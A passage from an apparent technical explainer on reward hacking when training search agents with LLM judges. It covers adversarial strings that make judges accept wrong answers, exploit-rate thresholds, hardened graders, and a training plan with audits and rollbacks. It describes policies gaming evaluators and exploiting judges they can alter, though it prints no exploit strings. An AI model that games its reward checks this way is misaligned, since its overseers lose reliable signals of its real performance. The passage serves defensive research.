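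Retraining a judge to reject known exploits can reduce over-optimisation, but the judge may still be open to new ones. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. During GRPO training, average false positives over ten runs fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search against the retrained judge found other strings, which the judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

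The new strings show that the judge was still flawed, but the prevented collapses show that the remaining flaws were too hard for that policy to find or too unreliable to be worth exploiting. In the exposure experiments, the policy never exploited a pattern that earned fewer than 1.92 undeserved rewards per step at the start. If a pattern appeared in 2% of 256 responses, cutting its acceptance rate from 61% to 31% would lower its undeserved rewards per step from 3.1 to 1.6, which is below that threshold. An imperfect patch can therefore be enough for a particular run, though the threshold may differ for other policies.

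Partial checks delay over-optimisation, which is useful because a training run may end before it sets in. Hardening the graders in a benchmark of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% without reducing task success. These gains may not carry over to a longer run or a stronger policy, so each needs a new audit.

Designers can also reduce the incentive to cheat. Gupta and Joshi report that policies more readily exploit an evaluator they can alter when reward is hard to earn honestly. Questions whose evidence is missing from the collection are an extreme case. Designers can give the agent an honest way to succeed on these questions by letting it report that the evidence is missing and checking that report.

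### The remedies in one training run

Suppose engineers want to train an agent to answer questions like the Burma one and write short, cited accounts of reigns like Narathu's. No study has tested all these remedies together, but the evidence suggests a plan like the following.

1. **Before training**, they remove questions whose evidence the collection lacks, then withhold passages from some others so that "the evidence is insufficient" becomes the right answer. They also run the evaluator on the starting agent's responses, including empty answers and irrelevant citations, to find tricks that already earn reward.
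2. **For short answers**, exact match with aliases supplies most of the reward. A strict model reviews the rejected answers and can rescue "Bagan dynasty", but only after people have checked how many wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts "Konbaung dynasty" because the answer sounds plausible, the rule is better alone.
3. **For searches**, evidence coverage supplies step rewards where the dataset lists the required facts. Elsewhere, a learned process reward counts only when all rollouts on a question fail, and its weight shrinks during training.
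4. **For accounts**, a critic picks the claim its cited page is least likely to support, and a validator opens the page. The critic trains along with the agent. A separate list of required facts guards against accounts that avoid errors by leaving things out.
5. **During training**, a moderate KL penalty slows the spread of rare exploits, and the engineers save the agent at regular intervals. At each one, people read 60 rewarded rollouts and open the citations. If a trick is spreading, the engineers go back to an earlier version and repair the evaluator before continuing.

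The engineers keep the retriever fixed during these steps so that changes in the reward reflect changes in the reasoner. The retriever needs its own audit when they train it next. If it is rewarded only for accepted answers, it could learn to return passages that contain likely answers or that make a weak account look well supported. Relevance labels on individual passages would discourage this, and a held-out set of questions with known evidence would show whether the retriever still finds the link between Naratheinkha and his father.
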